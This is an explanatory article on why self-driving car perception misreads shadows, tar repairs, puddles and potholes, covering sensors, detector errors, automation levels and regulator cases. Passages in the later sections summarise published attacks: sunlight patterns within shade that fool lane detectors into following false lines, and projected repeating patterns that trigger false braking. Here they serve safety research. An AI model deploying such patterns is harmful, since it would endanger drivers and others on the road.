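# Self-driving cars that misread shadows and road damage, and when they should ask a human

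## How a self-driving car reads the road

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. It steers, accelerates and brakes based on the output of a perception system, which turns sensor data into a description of the road and the things on it. Some of these cars need a person at the wheel who watches all the time. Others carry passengers without a human driver. Waymo (2026), an American robotaxi company, reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles this way.

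A perception system has to judge the road surface as well as the traffic, and it can misread dark patches on asphalt. A patch may be a tree's shadow, a tar repair, a puddle or a pothole. The car may brake for a shadow and surprise the driver behind, or ignore a pothole and drop a wheel into it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car reaches a half-metre-long patch 30 metres ahead in a little over two seconds.

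### What the sensors measure

Most developers of driverless cars combine cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which measures it with radio waves). Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system. Tesla's driver-assistance system uses only cameras, according to Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*.

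A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. For a matt surface such as asphalt, Sato, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Intrinsic Image Decomposition with LiDAR Intensity*, write the brightness in the image as *I* = *R* · *S*, where *R* is the share of light that the surface reflects and *S* is the light that falls on it. The camera measures only *I*. For example, tar that reflects 5 percent of full sunlight has the same brightness, 0.05, as old asphalt that reflects 15 percent but lies in a shadow with a third of the light. A pothole can also produce this value, because its walls block some of the light.

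Darkness is weak evidence of a hole. The 2026 version of *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* instructs its image-reading model to treat darker shadows as a sign of greater depth, and to sort holes into those under 2 centimetres deep, those of 2 to 5, and those over 5. A camera cannot directly check a guess based on shadow, because it yields depth only through geometric estimation (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), for instance by comparing views from two positions. Better cameras help. Waymo credits its newest ones with picking out detail in deep shadow, and if the grain of the asphalt continues undisturbed through the dark area, a hole is less likely.

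Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and, in the common design, times their echoes, so it measures distance regardless of sunlight. It also records how strong each echo is. *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes* (Sato, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) shows one street scene in three versions. The camera image shows a painted white line and cast shadows. The lidar distance map shows neither. The map of echo strength shows the line but not the shadows, because echo strength depends on how well the surface reflects the laser, the distance and the angle of the beam, not on sunlight.

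Lidar has difficulty detecting shallow holes because few beams land in them. For a lidar mounted 2 metres above the road, a hole half a metre long and 5 centimetres deep fills about 0.06 degrees of the vertical view at 30 metres. A scanner whose lines are 0.2 degrees apart will put a line into the hole on roughly one sweep in three. That beam comes in at such a low angle that it hits the far wall, no more than about 3 centimetres down, and never reaches the floor. At 10 metres, two or three lines fall into the hole and at least one reaches the floor, but a car travelling at 50 km/h is then only about 0.7 seconds away.

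A wet road acts like a mirror and reflects the lidar pulse away from the car. In the driving data behind *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), wet roads were the main cause of missing lidar points on the road surface. A puddle can therefore leave a gap in the distance map whether or not there is a hole underneath.

| The dark patch is | Camera image | Lidar distance | Lidar echo strength |
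|---|---|---|---|
| a tree's shadow | dark | flat | same as the road around it |
| a tar repair | dark | flat | different, if tar reflects the laser differently |
| a puddle | often dark | few points or none | weak |
| a pothole | dark where the walls block light | a dip, if enough beams land in it | varies with the slope of the walls |

In theory, then, a car with lidar can separate all four, but the evidence is more modest. In 2023, Sato and colleagues added echo strength to a network that splits street images into surface and lighting. Its weighted rate of disagreement with human judgements of surface darkness fell from 28.7 to 22.7 percent. They used a surveying scanner with an angular resolution of 0.0009 degrees, far finer than the one in the example above. Human judgements of this kind are also unreliable. In the 2025 laboratory test, 8 of 38 human comparisons between points on a colour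 board were wrong, especially where a shadow fell across it.

Lighting barely affects radar and a shadow by itself produces no echo, so radar can help determine whether a dark shape stands up from the road. It is much less useful for detecting holes, so an empty radar picture is weak evidence that the surface is sound. Older automotive radar does not resolve height. Newer "4D" radar does, as *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) explains, but *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its returns as sparse and its height accuracy as limited. The road also produces clutter, and the filters that remove it may also remove valid returns, according to *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026). Dips in the road can also create false detections as the car approaches them, as *Systematic Categorization of Influencing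 Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) notes.

A car can also detect a pothole by driving over it. Accelerometers are cheap and work in the dark, but *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) notes that they register a hole only after a wheel has struck it, and they don't measure its size. The data can still be useful to a fleet because it helps the next car. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot that combines perception with physical feedback from the vehicle. The company had identified about 500 potholes in five metropolitan areas when the pilot began.

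### From sensor data to the brakes

Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, divide the driving software into three stages: sense, plan and act.

In the sensing stage, a neural network (a model that has learned from many labelled examples) processes each camera image and outputs a set of detections. For the patch, the output might be a box around the dark area, the label "pothole" and a confidence score of 0.62. The model gives each detection a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean that 62 out of 100 such patches are potholes. The software compares the score with a threshold, above which the car treats a detection as real. It would keep this detection at a threshold of 0.5 but discard it at 0.7, in which case the later stages would run as if the road were clear. Where developers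 set the threshold depends on how they weigh needless braking against missed hazards.

The software also combines detections across sensors and over successive moments, which is called sensor fusion. Waymo (2021) gives higher confidence in detections as a reason for carrying different kinds of sensor. A good fusion method should lower the pothole's score if the lidar points across the patch lie flat, and raise it if they dip. If there are no lidar points in the patch, or the car has no lidar, the software has to rely almost entirely on the camera's score of 0.62.

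This stage commonly produces two descriptions of the scene. An object list gives the type, position, size and speed of each thing around the car. An occupancy grid divides a map of the surroundings into cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. Holes fit the grid badly because the car should avoid them even though nothing stands in the cell, so developers have to give damaged road its own label or penalty.

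The planning stage uses the list and the grid to compute a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. The acting stage turns the trajectory into steering angle and brake force. These stages may not use the original image. If the planner receives an entry for a hazard in the lane 30 metres ahead, it plans the same response whether the entry came from road damage or a tree's shadow.

Some newer systems merge these stages into an end-to-end model, a single network trained as a whole that takes in sensor data and puts out a trajectory or direct control commands. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. It can still brake for a shadow, but the cause is harder to find because there may be no explicit detection with a score for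 an engineer to look up afterwards.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a reported hazard that is not there, or that the car can safely ignore. A false negative is a real hazard that the perception system does not report. If the car acts on the system's reports, a patch on the road leads to one of four outcomes.

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Real pothole** | correct detection | false negative: a wheel hits the hole |
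| **Shadow** | false positive: needless braking, with a risk from behind | correct: nothing to report |

Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the car detects more potholes but also stops for more shadows. Only better evidence or a better model can reduce errors in both rows at once.

False negatives can involve large objects as well as small holes. Popular Science describes a Tesla owner's footage in which the car appears to drive through a deer without braking. The owner said the car was in its driver-assistance mode. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thought a likely cause was that the deer and the pavement were similar shades of grey, which gave the software few features to work with.

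### Who is driving

A car's options for handling a doubtful patch of road depend on whether anyone is at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the standard vocabulary. SAE, an association of engineers, deprecates the term "self-driving", but the public still uses it. J3016 defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation).

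At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls speed, or does both, while a human driver supervises at all times and does the rest of the driving. J3016 calls these driver support features, but the more familiar name is driver assistance. If the system brakes for a shadow or misses a pothole, the driver is supposed to notice and correct it.

At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set limits and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Such a car is driverless in the sense that nobody at the wheel is responsible for it and its passengers have no duty to watch the road. Level 5 removes the limits. At Level 3, the system also does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. If a patch of shadow or road damage is two seconds ahead, the car would reach it before that time is up.

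An automated system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include the condition of the road. One of J3016's examples is a system that works only on freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A developer could in principle exclude badly potholed streets too, but the car would still have to recognise such a street on reaching it.

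When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car enters a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The car may pull off the road or stop in its lane, and the remaining risk is not necessarily small. In an earlier simulation, several members of Brettin's group studied a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this braking potentially unsafe under their assumptions.

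People can also help a driverless car remotely, and J3016 distinguishes two forms of help that news reports often confuse. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the car still does the driving. In the standard's example, which is similar to the dark patch, a car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

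### Drive on, slow down, or ask

With a score of 0.62 and two seconds to go, the car has three choices.

The car can drive on, which is the right choice for a shadow. A driverless car would not get far if it stopped for every small branch, according to Popular Science.

The car can slow down or stop. Slowing down is safer and also gives the car more time to use its close-range lidar readings, because lidar lines that land on either side of a hole at 30 metres fall into it at 10. However, slowing or stopping delays the passengers and the traffic behind.

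The car can also ask a human. In a driver-assistance car, that person is already at the wheel and should already be looking at the road. A driverless car has to send the question over a mobile network to someone who must study the scene before answering, perhaps by marking the patch as clear road. Two seconds is very little time for that, so with a patch this close the car will usually have to brake first. The best-practice guide from AVSC (2023), an SAE industry consortium, describes cars that reach a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed what they were designed for and can then request assistance.

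## Why a shadow can look like an obstacle

For each pixel, a camera records only the product of the surface's reflectance and the light falling on it. An image of a million pixels therefore gives a million equations with two million unknowns. A higher-resolution camera doesn't solve this, because each extra pixel adds one equation and two unknowns.

Bright marks are as ambiguous as dark ones. We can see this if we keep the earlier figures for asphalt, tar and shade and add worn white paint that reflects 45 percent of the light.

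| Surface | Reflectance | Light | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| asphalt in sun | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| worn paint in shade | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| tar in sun | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| asphalt in shade | 0.15 | 1/3 | 0.05 |

A painted line in the shade has a brightness of 0.15 against a background of 0.05. A strip of sunlight falling through a gap in a fence onto bare, shaded asphalt produces the same brightness values, so comparing neighbouring pixels can't distinguish it from the painted line.

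The rest of the image holds clues, such as the softness of an edge. The sun is a disc about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge blurs by roughly a centimetre for every metre between the branch and the road. A branch 5 metres away casts an edge about 5 centimetres wide, while the edge of a painted line or a tar repair is usually sharper. This blur becomes hard for a camera to detect from far away. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view and sits 1.5 metres above the road, 5 centimetres of road 30 metres away covers about one pixel across the lane and a twentieth of a pixel along it. A whole half-metre patch is about 11 pixels wide and half a pixel tall. A lens with a narrower view puts more pixels on the patch, but the low viewing angle still squashes the road surface.

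### From a dark shape to a reported object

The early layers of an object detector typically respond to abrupt changes in brightness, and later layers combine these edges into outlines and parts. A tree's shadow can have a closed outline and strong contrast, as a tyre or a dead animal on the road would. Real vehicles also usually have a dark band beneath them, so a network trained on many vehicles may learn to use dark bands as a shortcut for detecting vehicles.

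Strong contrast also hides the asphalt texture that would show that the road continues undisturbed under a shadow. A camera that sets its exposure for sunlit road has few brightness levels left for the shade, so the texture fades there.

Estimating distance from a single camera adds another error, because it often relies on the assumption that the road is flat and that objects stand on it. Under that assumption, the lower an object's base appears in the image, the nearer the object is. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a flat shadow stretches from 30 to 40 metres ahead, the line of sight to the shadow's far edge passes 1.5 × (1 − 30/40) = 0.375 metres above the road at the 30-metre mark. A shadow that the car can safely drive over therefore fills the same rows of the image as an upright board 37.5 centimetres tall and 30 metres away, for which the car should brake.

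Shadows can also make the software misjudge the distance to real objects. If a vehicle 30 metres ahead casts a 3-metre shadow towards the camera, and the software mistakes the near edge of the shadow for the bottom of the vehicle, it will estimate that the vehicle is 27 metres away.

A shadow can also move like traffic. A truck in the next lane may cast a shadow across the car's own lane, and that shadow travels at the truck's speed. When the sun is behind the car and 10 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 metres tall casts its own shadow about 8.5 metres ahead. On a straight, level road, that shadow stays the same distance ahead at any speed, like a vehicle matching the car's speed.

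### False ruts and false lane lines

The clearest example from road inspection involves ruts, the long depressions that wheels press into a road. In *Road Rutting Detection using Deep Learning on Images*, Saha, Arya and colleagues (2022) selected 949 images from Japan out of more than 100,000. Most came from vehicle cameras, phones and a public collection of Tokyo street views. The team used 806 images for training and 143 for testing, and compared four generations of YOLO, a family of detectors that draw boxes around objects, with two segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

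When the dark shadows of overhead electric wires ran lengthwise along the road, all the models, both detectors and segmentation networks, labelled them as ruts in most cases. Their shape explains much of this, because such a shadow is long, narrow and parallel to the lane, like a rut. Tree shadows caused fewer problems. One detector, YOLOv6, reported ruts in some of them, while the segmentation networks classified them correctly.

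Saha and colleagues found these errors by looking through the predictions and give no error rate for shadows. They had also discarded images with dark shadows or wire shadows when building the dataset. The best detector's average precision of 61.6 percent was therefore measured after they had removed much of the hardest material. As a partial remedy, they added rut-free images to the training set, including some with tree shadows. This improved the models, and they suggest doing the same for wires. Other damage detectors face similar confusion. *RDD4D* (2025), for example, lists unwanted shadows among the ambiguities in its road-damage images.

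There are better measurements for lane detectors, which find the lines that a car steers between. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 undisturbed images from a driving simulator, then tested them on pairs of scenes, one with a disturbance such as a shadow and one without. The shadows came from streetlights, fences, railings and wires. With railings and wires, a detector can mistake either the dark shadow or the bright gap beside it for a line.

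The benchmark uses two scores. Accuracy is the share of points on real lane lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of the right position. The F1 score also penalises lines that the detector invents. Averaged over the seven detectors, the scores fell by these amounts:

| Disturbance | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| traffic hiding the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
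| shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Of the four types of disturbance, shadows lowered accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive. Reflections did slightly more harm to F1, the score that captures false lines. The strength of the disturbance mattered more than its type. Across all four types, the mildest setting lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe lowered it by 19.1.

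These drops may differ in size on real streets. A detector trained on real highway images had an F1 score of 96.8 on real test images and 48.3 on the simulated test set, so the two sets differ in more than their shadows. The team also tested four driving models that combine vision with language. Shadows lowered their scores by only 0.56 points, but that test graded written answers about the scene, and a model can describe a road correctly while placing a lane line half a metre off.

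*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) studies deliberate deception. The researchers searched for patterns of sunlight within shade that would look like lane lines, and found some that misled all three detectors they tested. In simulation, the patterns made an open-source driver-assistance system leave its proper path in up to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario. On a closed site, a real car running the same system followed false lines into cardboard barriers. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary shade causes a car to leave its lane. In a separate test, 83.6 percent of participants failed to notice the pattern in simulated driving videos, so a driver who is supposed to correct the car may not realize that anything is wrong.

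### Swaying branches

In still air, a tree's shadow stays fixed on the road. As the car approaches, the shadow moves through the image with the surrounding asphalt, so software that compares frames can classify it as part of the surface. When wind moves the branches, the shadow shifts relative to the asphalt, and the software can no longer use this cue.

A branch's shadow can move much faster than the branch itself. When the branch dips, its shadow shifts along the ground by the drop divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 20 degrees, a branch that drops 30 centimetres in half a second moves its shadow about 82 centimetres, or 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walking pace. A tracker that links detections from frame to frame may assign this speed to the dark patch, and the planner may predict that the patch will move into the car's path, as it would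 for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

Leaves make tracking even harder. As the gaps between them open and close, one patch splits into two, or two merge, and an object seems to appear from nowhere. The software can eventually recognise a swaying shadow because it moves back and forth without leaving its place, but this takes at least one full swing. If a swing takes a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

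Neither the rut study nor the lane benchmark measures this effect, because Saha and colleagues tested single images and Zhang and colleagues included no tree shadows. The case for treating swaying branches as a separate hazard is therefore based on geometry and on how trackers work.

### Tree shadows on real roads

IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, drove a Tesla Model 3 with its driver-assistance features on (IIHS, 2018). In 180 miles the car slowed unexpectedly 12 times, and seven of those coincided with tree shadows on the road. The other five involved oncoming vehicles in another lane or vehicles crossing far ahead. The braking was mild and brief, and the engineers did not consider it unsafe in the conditions they met.

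Seven events in 180 miles is about one every 26 miles. The error rate per shadow can't be calculated without a count of the shadows the car passed at full speed. The test also covered only one car, with the software of its day, and braking near a shadow does not prove that the shadow triggered the brakes.

In 2018, engineers at Uber, which was then developing driverless cars, said that tree shadows made its cars stop or call for remote assistance. Uber denied it. This disputed account is weaker evidence than the IIHS count, but it describes the situation where stopping for a harmless shadow is most awkward, because nobody is at the wheel to press the accelerator.

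*ODI Resume* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, closed an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on faster roads. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Software updates in early 2022 targeted the problem, but NHTSA noted that complaints rose and fell with publicity, so the decline is not a reliable measure of how well the software now handles shadows.

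A single case can be hard to interpret. Torque News' *My Rented 2023 Tesla Model Y Had Just Passed Below the Shadows* relays an undated report from a driver whose Tesla, running version 12.6.4 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, steered around something on a residential road. The driver thought it was either the shadow of electric lines or a bike-lane marking. It never happened again, even in the same spot. That would fit a shadow, which changes with the hour and the weather, but it would also fit many other causes.

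### Remedies that act on the image

**Shadow removal** software estimates which pixels lie in shadow and how much light they have lost, then brightens them to approximate the picture the camera would have taken in even light. For example, if a shadow lets through a third of the light, the software raises the brightness of the shaded asphalt from 0.05 to 0.15, and it blends into the rest of the road.

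The first step is risky because the software may mistake tar at 0.05 for a shadow. It would then brighten the tar to 0.15 as well, and the repair would vanish from the image. A dark pothole could vanish the same way, so a correction meant to prevent false positives could cause a false negative. *SARU* (2026), which studies aerial images, says that dark vehicles are commonly misclassified as shadow, and finds that blur left by shadow removal makes vehicles harder to detect. Brightening also amplifies the camera's noise, threefold in the example above.

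Shadow-removal methods can also fail on bright gaps. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* explains that methods that rely heavily on brightness tend to leave a sunlit strip inside a shadow untouched, because it doesn't look like shadow. Such a method can remove a dark false line and still leave a bright one.

**Illumination-invariant features** remove the need to find the shadow. The software replaces brightness with a quantity that changes little when the light does, such as each pixel's ratio of red to green. If shade cuts both colours to a third, the ratio stays the same and the shadow disappears.

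Using the ratio of red to green light to hide shadows works poorly on roads. Asphalt, tar and white paint are all close to grey, so they reflect red and green in nearly equal amounts and their ratios are almost the same. Hiding the shadow this way can therefore hide tar repairs and lane lines too. Shade also receives much of its light from the blue sky, so the colours do not dim equally. More elaborate combinations of colours can correct for this, but in very dark pixels the camera's noise may exceed the small differences they depend on.

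A car can tell a flat shadow from an upright object by comparing several frames. The shadow that matched a board 37.5 centimetres tall stretched from 30 to 40 metres ahead. After the car has driven 10 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h, the shadow stretches from 20 to 30 metres ahead. Its far edge then appears about 4 pixels higher in the 1,280-pixel image than the top of a real board would. For a half-metre patch, the difference is less than half a pixel, which is too small to rely on. The calculation also fails for swaying shadows, because it assumes that the scene stands still.

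Some systems use successive frames only to check that a detection persists. This filters out brief false detections, but a fixed shadow persists as reliably as a real object. In the attack study, tracking lane lines over time filtered out 58.5 to 68.0 percent of the false lines, but the rest were still accepted.

**Stereo** compares images taken by two cameras at the same instant, so the car doesn't have to move. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and the same resolution as before, a point at 30 metres shifts by 6.4 pixels and one at 40 metres by 4.8. The shift would therefore show that the far edge of the long shadow is on the road, farther away than the top of an upright board would be.

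To measure the shift, the software must match each point in one image to the same point in the other, and repeated patterns make this difficult. For example, if a fence 10 metres away has slats every 10 centimetres, each slat shifts by 19.2 pixels and is 6.4 pixels from its neighbours. If the software matches a slat to the wrong neighbour, it places the fence at 7.5 or 15 metres. Researchers found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger braking.

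The researchers warn that such errors can also arise naturally. A railing's shadow on the road is one such repeated pattern, although their driving test used a vehicle. They developed software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match, and they also modified the AI models. Neither change would help much with a small patch far away, because the shift differs by only about a tenth of a pixel between the near and far edges of a half-metre patch at 30 metres.

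## Why potholes, patches and worn markings are hard to read

A self-driving car can mistake a flat shadow for a solid obstacle. It can also miss the depth of a pothole, which looks almost flat from a distance because the road in front of it hides most of its inside.

### How much of a hole a camera can see

A camera sees only the top of a distant pothole's far wall, because the near edge hides the rest. If the camera is at height *h* above a level road and the near edge of a hole of length *w* is a distance *d* ahead, the line of sight that just clears that edge drops by *h*/*d* for every metre it travels. It drops *w* · *h*/*d* while crossing the hole, which is the height of the visible strip of wall. For a hole half a metre long, 30 metres away, and a camera 1.5 metres up, the strip is 2.5 centimetres tall.

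An object of height *H* covers *f* · *H*/*d* pixels in the image, where *f* is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The hole covers *f* · *h* · *w* / (*d*(*d* + *w*)) pixels, the gap between its near and far edges in the image. The table uses *f* = 2,000, about three times the magnification of the 1,280-pixel camera in the shadow examples, and adds a box 10 centimetres tall for comparison.

| Distance | Height of the hole in the image | Height of the box in the image | Visible part of the far wall |
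|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.6 pixels | 7 pixels | 2.5 cm |
| 20 m | 3.7 pixels | 10 pixels | 3.8 cm |
| 10 m | 14 pixels | 20 pixels | 7.5 cm |

The box's image shrinks in proportion to distance, while the hole's shrinks roughly with the square of distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast needs up to sixteen times the magnification to see the same hole in time to stop. The increase is smaller at low speeds, because the distance covered during the reaction time makes up more of the stopping distance.

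A flat tar repair half a metre long fills the same 1.6 pixels as the hole, so the camera can't tell them apart by their height in the image. It also can't tell how deep the hole is from 30 metres away, because every hole of this length deeper than 2.5 centimetres shows the same strip of wall. The floor of a 5-centimetre hole comes into view only at 15 metres, 1.1 seconds before a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches it. The floor of a 10-centimetre hole comes into view at 7.5 metres, which leaves about half a second.

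Robotics engineers struggled to detect holes and ditches, which they call "negative obstacles", off-road long before robotaxis. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Negative Obstacle Detection*, an undated page on a finished project, describes detection at useful ranges as nearly impossible for laser sensors and difficult for cameras. The problem persists at close range. For *ShadowNav* (2023), a study of navigation for lunar rovers, researchers photographed real holes at night with a pair of stereo cameras. The depth map captured the far edge of a hole at 5 metres but only scattered points there at 10, which is workable for a rover but not for a car in traffic.

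### From dark blobs to learned detectors

*Computer Vision for Road Imaging and Pothole Detection* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2022) sorts two decades of methods into four groups: hand-written rules for flat images, 3D measurement of the road surface, learned detectors, and combinations of these.

The hand-written methods clean up the image, split its pixels into two sets, pick out regions that could be damage, and tidy the result. Most use a brightness threshold to split the pixels. Otsu's method, a common choice, finds the threshold that leaves the brightness values within each set as similar as possible. The software then looks for regions that fit three assumptions: potholes are concave, have a coarser texture than the surrounding road, and have darker pixels "due to shadows".

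The third assumption can lead to both false alarms and missed potholes. In the earlier figures, sunlit asphalt had a brightness of 0.15, while tar in the sun and asphalt in the shade both had 0.05. Otsu's method would set the threshold between these values and pass on both dark regions as possible potholes. It also splits every image into a darker and a lighter part, even when the road is undamaged. A shallow, sunlit hole with pale gravel at the bottom may be brighter than the asphalt, so it never becomes a candidate.

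Texture can help in some of these cases. A 2011 method described by Ma and colleagues fits an ellipse around the damaged region and accepts it as a pothole only if the inside is grainier than the road outside. The method needs a close view, because a region less than two pixels tall has no useful texture to measure.

Three-dimensional methods fit a plane or a gently curved surface to measured points on the road, then pick out the points that lie below it. A shadow doesn't move any points, so in principle it shouldn't be mistaken for damage. But Ma and colleagues note that laser scanners for this work need dedicated, expensive survey vehicles, and that direct sunlight overwhelms the cheap games-console depth cameras some researchers have used. They rate stereo cameras as cheaper and more reliable than either.

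Some newer methods apply Otsu's threshold to a stereo depth map instead of a brightness image, and Ma and colleagues report that it typically works better there. Much of the trouble with the older methods therefore came from using brightness as the input. Range is still a problem, because even at *f* = 2,000, the stereo pair described earlier would register a difference in shift of only a third of a pixel across a half-metre patch at 30 metres. An inspection vehicle can wait until it is closer, and its software can finish the analysis overnight.

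Even without a hand-written rule about darkness, a detector can learn from its training images to associate dark areas with potholes. Sahoo, Mohanty and Mishra (2025), in *iWatchRoad*, trained a YOLO detector on more than 7,000 dashcam frames from Indian roads, shot by day and night and in rain and sun. They found that models trained only on examples of potholes produced more false positives. Without enough counter-examples, these models tended to label shadows and utility covers as potholes because they were dark. This is called a shortcut, because the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define a pothole.

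Sahoo and colleagues added training frames without potholes that showed cracks, shadows, debris, oil stains and utility covers. Each false report on such a frame counts as an error during training, so the model has to learn features that distinguish potholes, such as a broken edge or an irregular outline. They say this reduced false positives but give no error rates. The gain should be smaller for distant potholes, which they describe as indistinct dark regions in dashcam frames, because training can't recover a broken edge that the camera didn't resolve.

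Test images also need to include things that can be mistaken for road damage. The crack dataset in *Vehicular Road Crack Detection with Deep Learning* (2025) deliberately includes shadows, zebra crossings, oil spots, fallen leaves and moss, so a detector that labels every dark mark as a crack should score lower on it.

A car also has to run the detector on its own computer. *From Cloud to Edge* compared five lightweight models for outlining potholes with a much larger one, on 119 potholes. It scored them by overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The lightweight models averaged between 0.71 and 0.81 against the large model's outlines, and between 5.9 and 12.6 percent of the potholes changed risk category as a result. The large model's outlines were also imperfect, with an average overlap of 0.78 against hand-drawn outlines in a different dataset. In every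 case the software received a box showing where the pothole was, so these results leave out the harder task of finding it.

### People disagree about the labels

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people drew, and *RDD4D* notes that damage types have no agreed definitions. A trained engineer and a volunteer may label the same frame differently. Braking marks, peeling paint and fallen branches can look like damage, and a failing patch hides the shape of the hole beneath it.

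Some road-damage categories are a poor fit for driving. *CNN Model & Tuning for Global Road Damage Detection* (2021) reproduces a scheme from a Japanese maintenance guidebook that puts rutting, bumps, potholes and separation into a single class. The study calls this class "pothole". A detector could score well on it without learning to tell a hole from a bump. Potholes are also scarce in the Japanese data. *Road Damage Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes a set of 9,053 images with 15,435 boxes, explains that road managers repair such damage as soon as it occurs.

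Labellers also disagree about how many separate defects they are looking at. The ambiguous cases listed in *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) include stains, painted markings, manhole edges, and crack networks that could count as one large crack or several small ones. Suppose a labeller draws one box around a network and the detector draws four smaller boxes inside it. If none of the four overlaps enough with the large one, the scoring software records one missed crack and four false positives, even though the detector found all the damage.

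Reviewing road damage labels improves them, but also shows how unreliable the first labels were. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), 130 people labelled roads in drone images taken after disasters, and spot checks then changed the labels on 78.5 kilometres of road, or 12 percent. The percentage may be different for dashcam footage, because labelling it is a different task.

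Agreement is weaker still on how bad a pothole is. *From Cloud to Edge* uses the three depth grades described earlier, judged from images alone. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A commercial model that reads images and text matched the human consensus grade for 55.3 percent of 38 potholes. Chance would have produced about 34 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The model's kappa was 0.32, while pairs of people averaged 0.45. The correction matters because a smaller model that defaulted to the most common grade still matched 39.5 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.007.

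These numbers depend heavily on the panel. On a separate panel that graded without seeing the model's predictions, people agreed with one another more (0.605) and with the commercial model much less (0.139). The samples are small, so a gap of a few hundredths between two graders may not mean much.

The cheaper graders in the same study also used a second shortcut, based on size. The researchers trained them on distant potholes, where a large, detailed image usually meant a severe hole. When the researchers tested them on 151 potholes photographed from about a metre away, the graders put 138 in the worst class, and their agreement with measured depth was slightly worse than chance.

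### Holes full of water and flooded roads

When rain fills a pothole to the brim, the water sits level with the road and hides the hole's sides and depth. Most lidar pulses that hit the water bounce away from the car.

A puddle looks dark if it reflects trees, or brighter than the asphalt if it reflects open sky. A camera 1.5 metres up views a puddle 30 metres ahead at such a shallow angle that the water reflects roughly 73 percent of the light that hits it. At 10 metres it reflects about 40 percent, and some of the bottom may show through if the water is clear. Sahoo and colleagues found that models trained only on clear daylight images did poorly on wet roads.

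Depth is also hard to judge on a flooded street. The sensors may locate the water's surface, but water 10 centimetres deep can look identical to water 60 centimetres deep. Kerbs, the wheels of parked cars and a map of ground height give clues about the depth.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going, according to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. The event led Waymo to review similar cases involving high speeds and impassable floods, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

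The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. It is unusual for this subject because the perception system did report the hazard. According to the filing, the defect was in how the car responded. On faster roads, it might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. Slowing down is a sensible reaction to doubt because it gives the car time for a better look, but the car still has to stop if the doubt remains.

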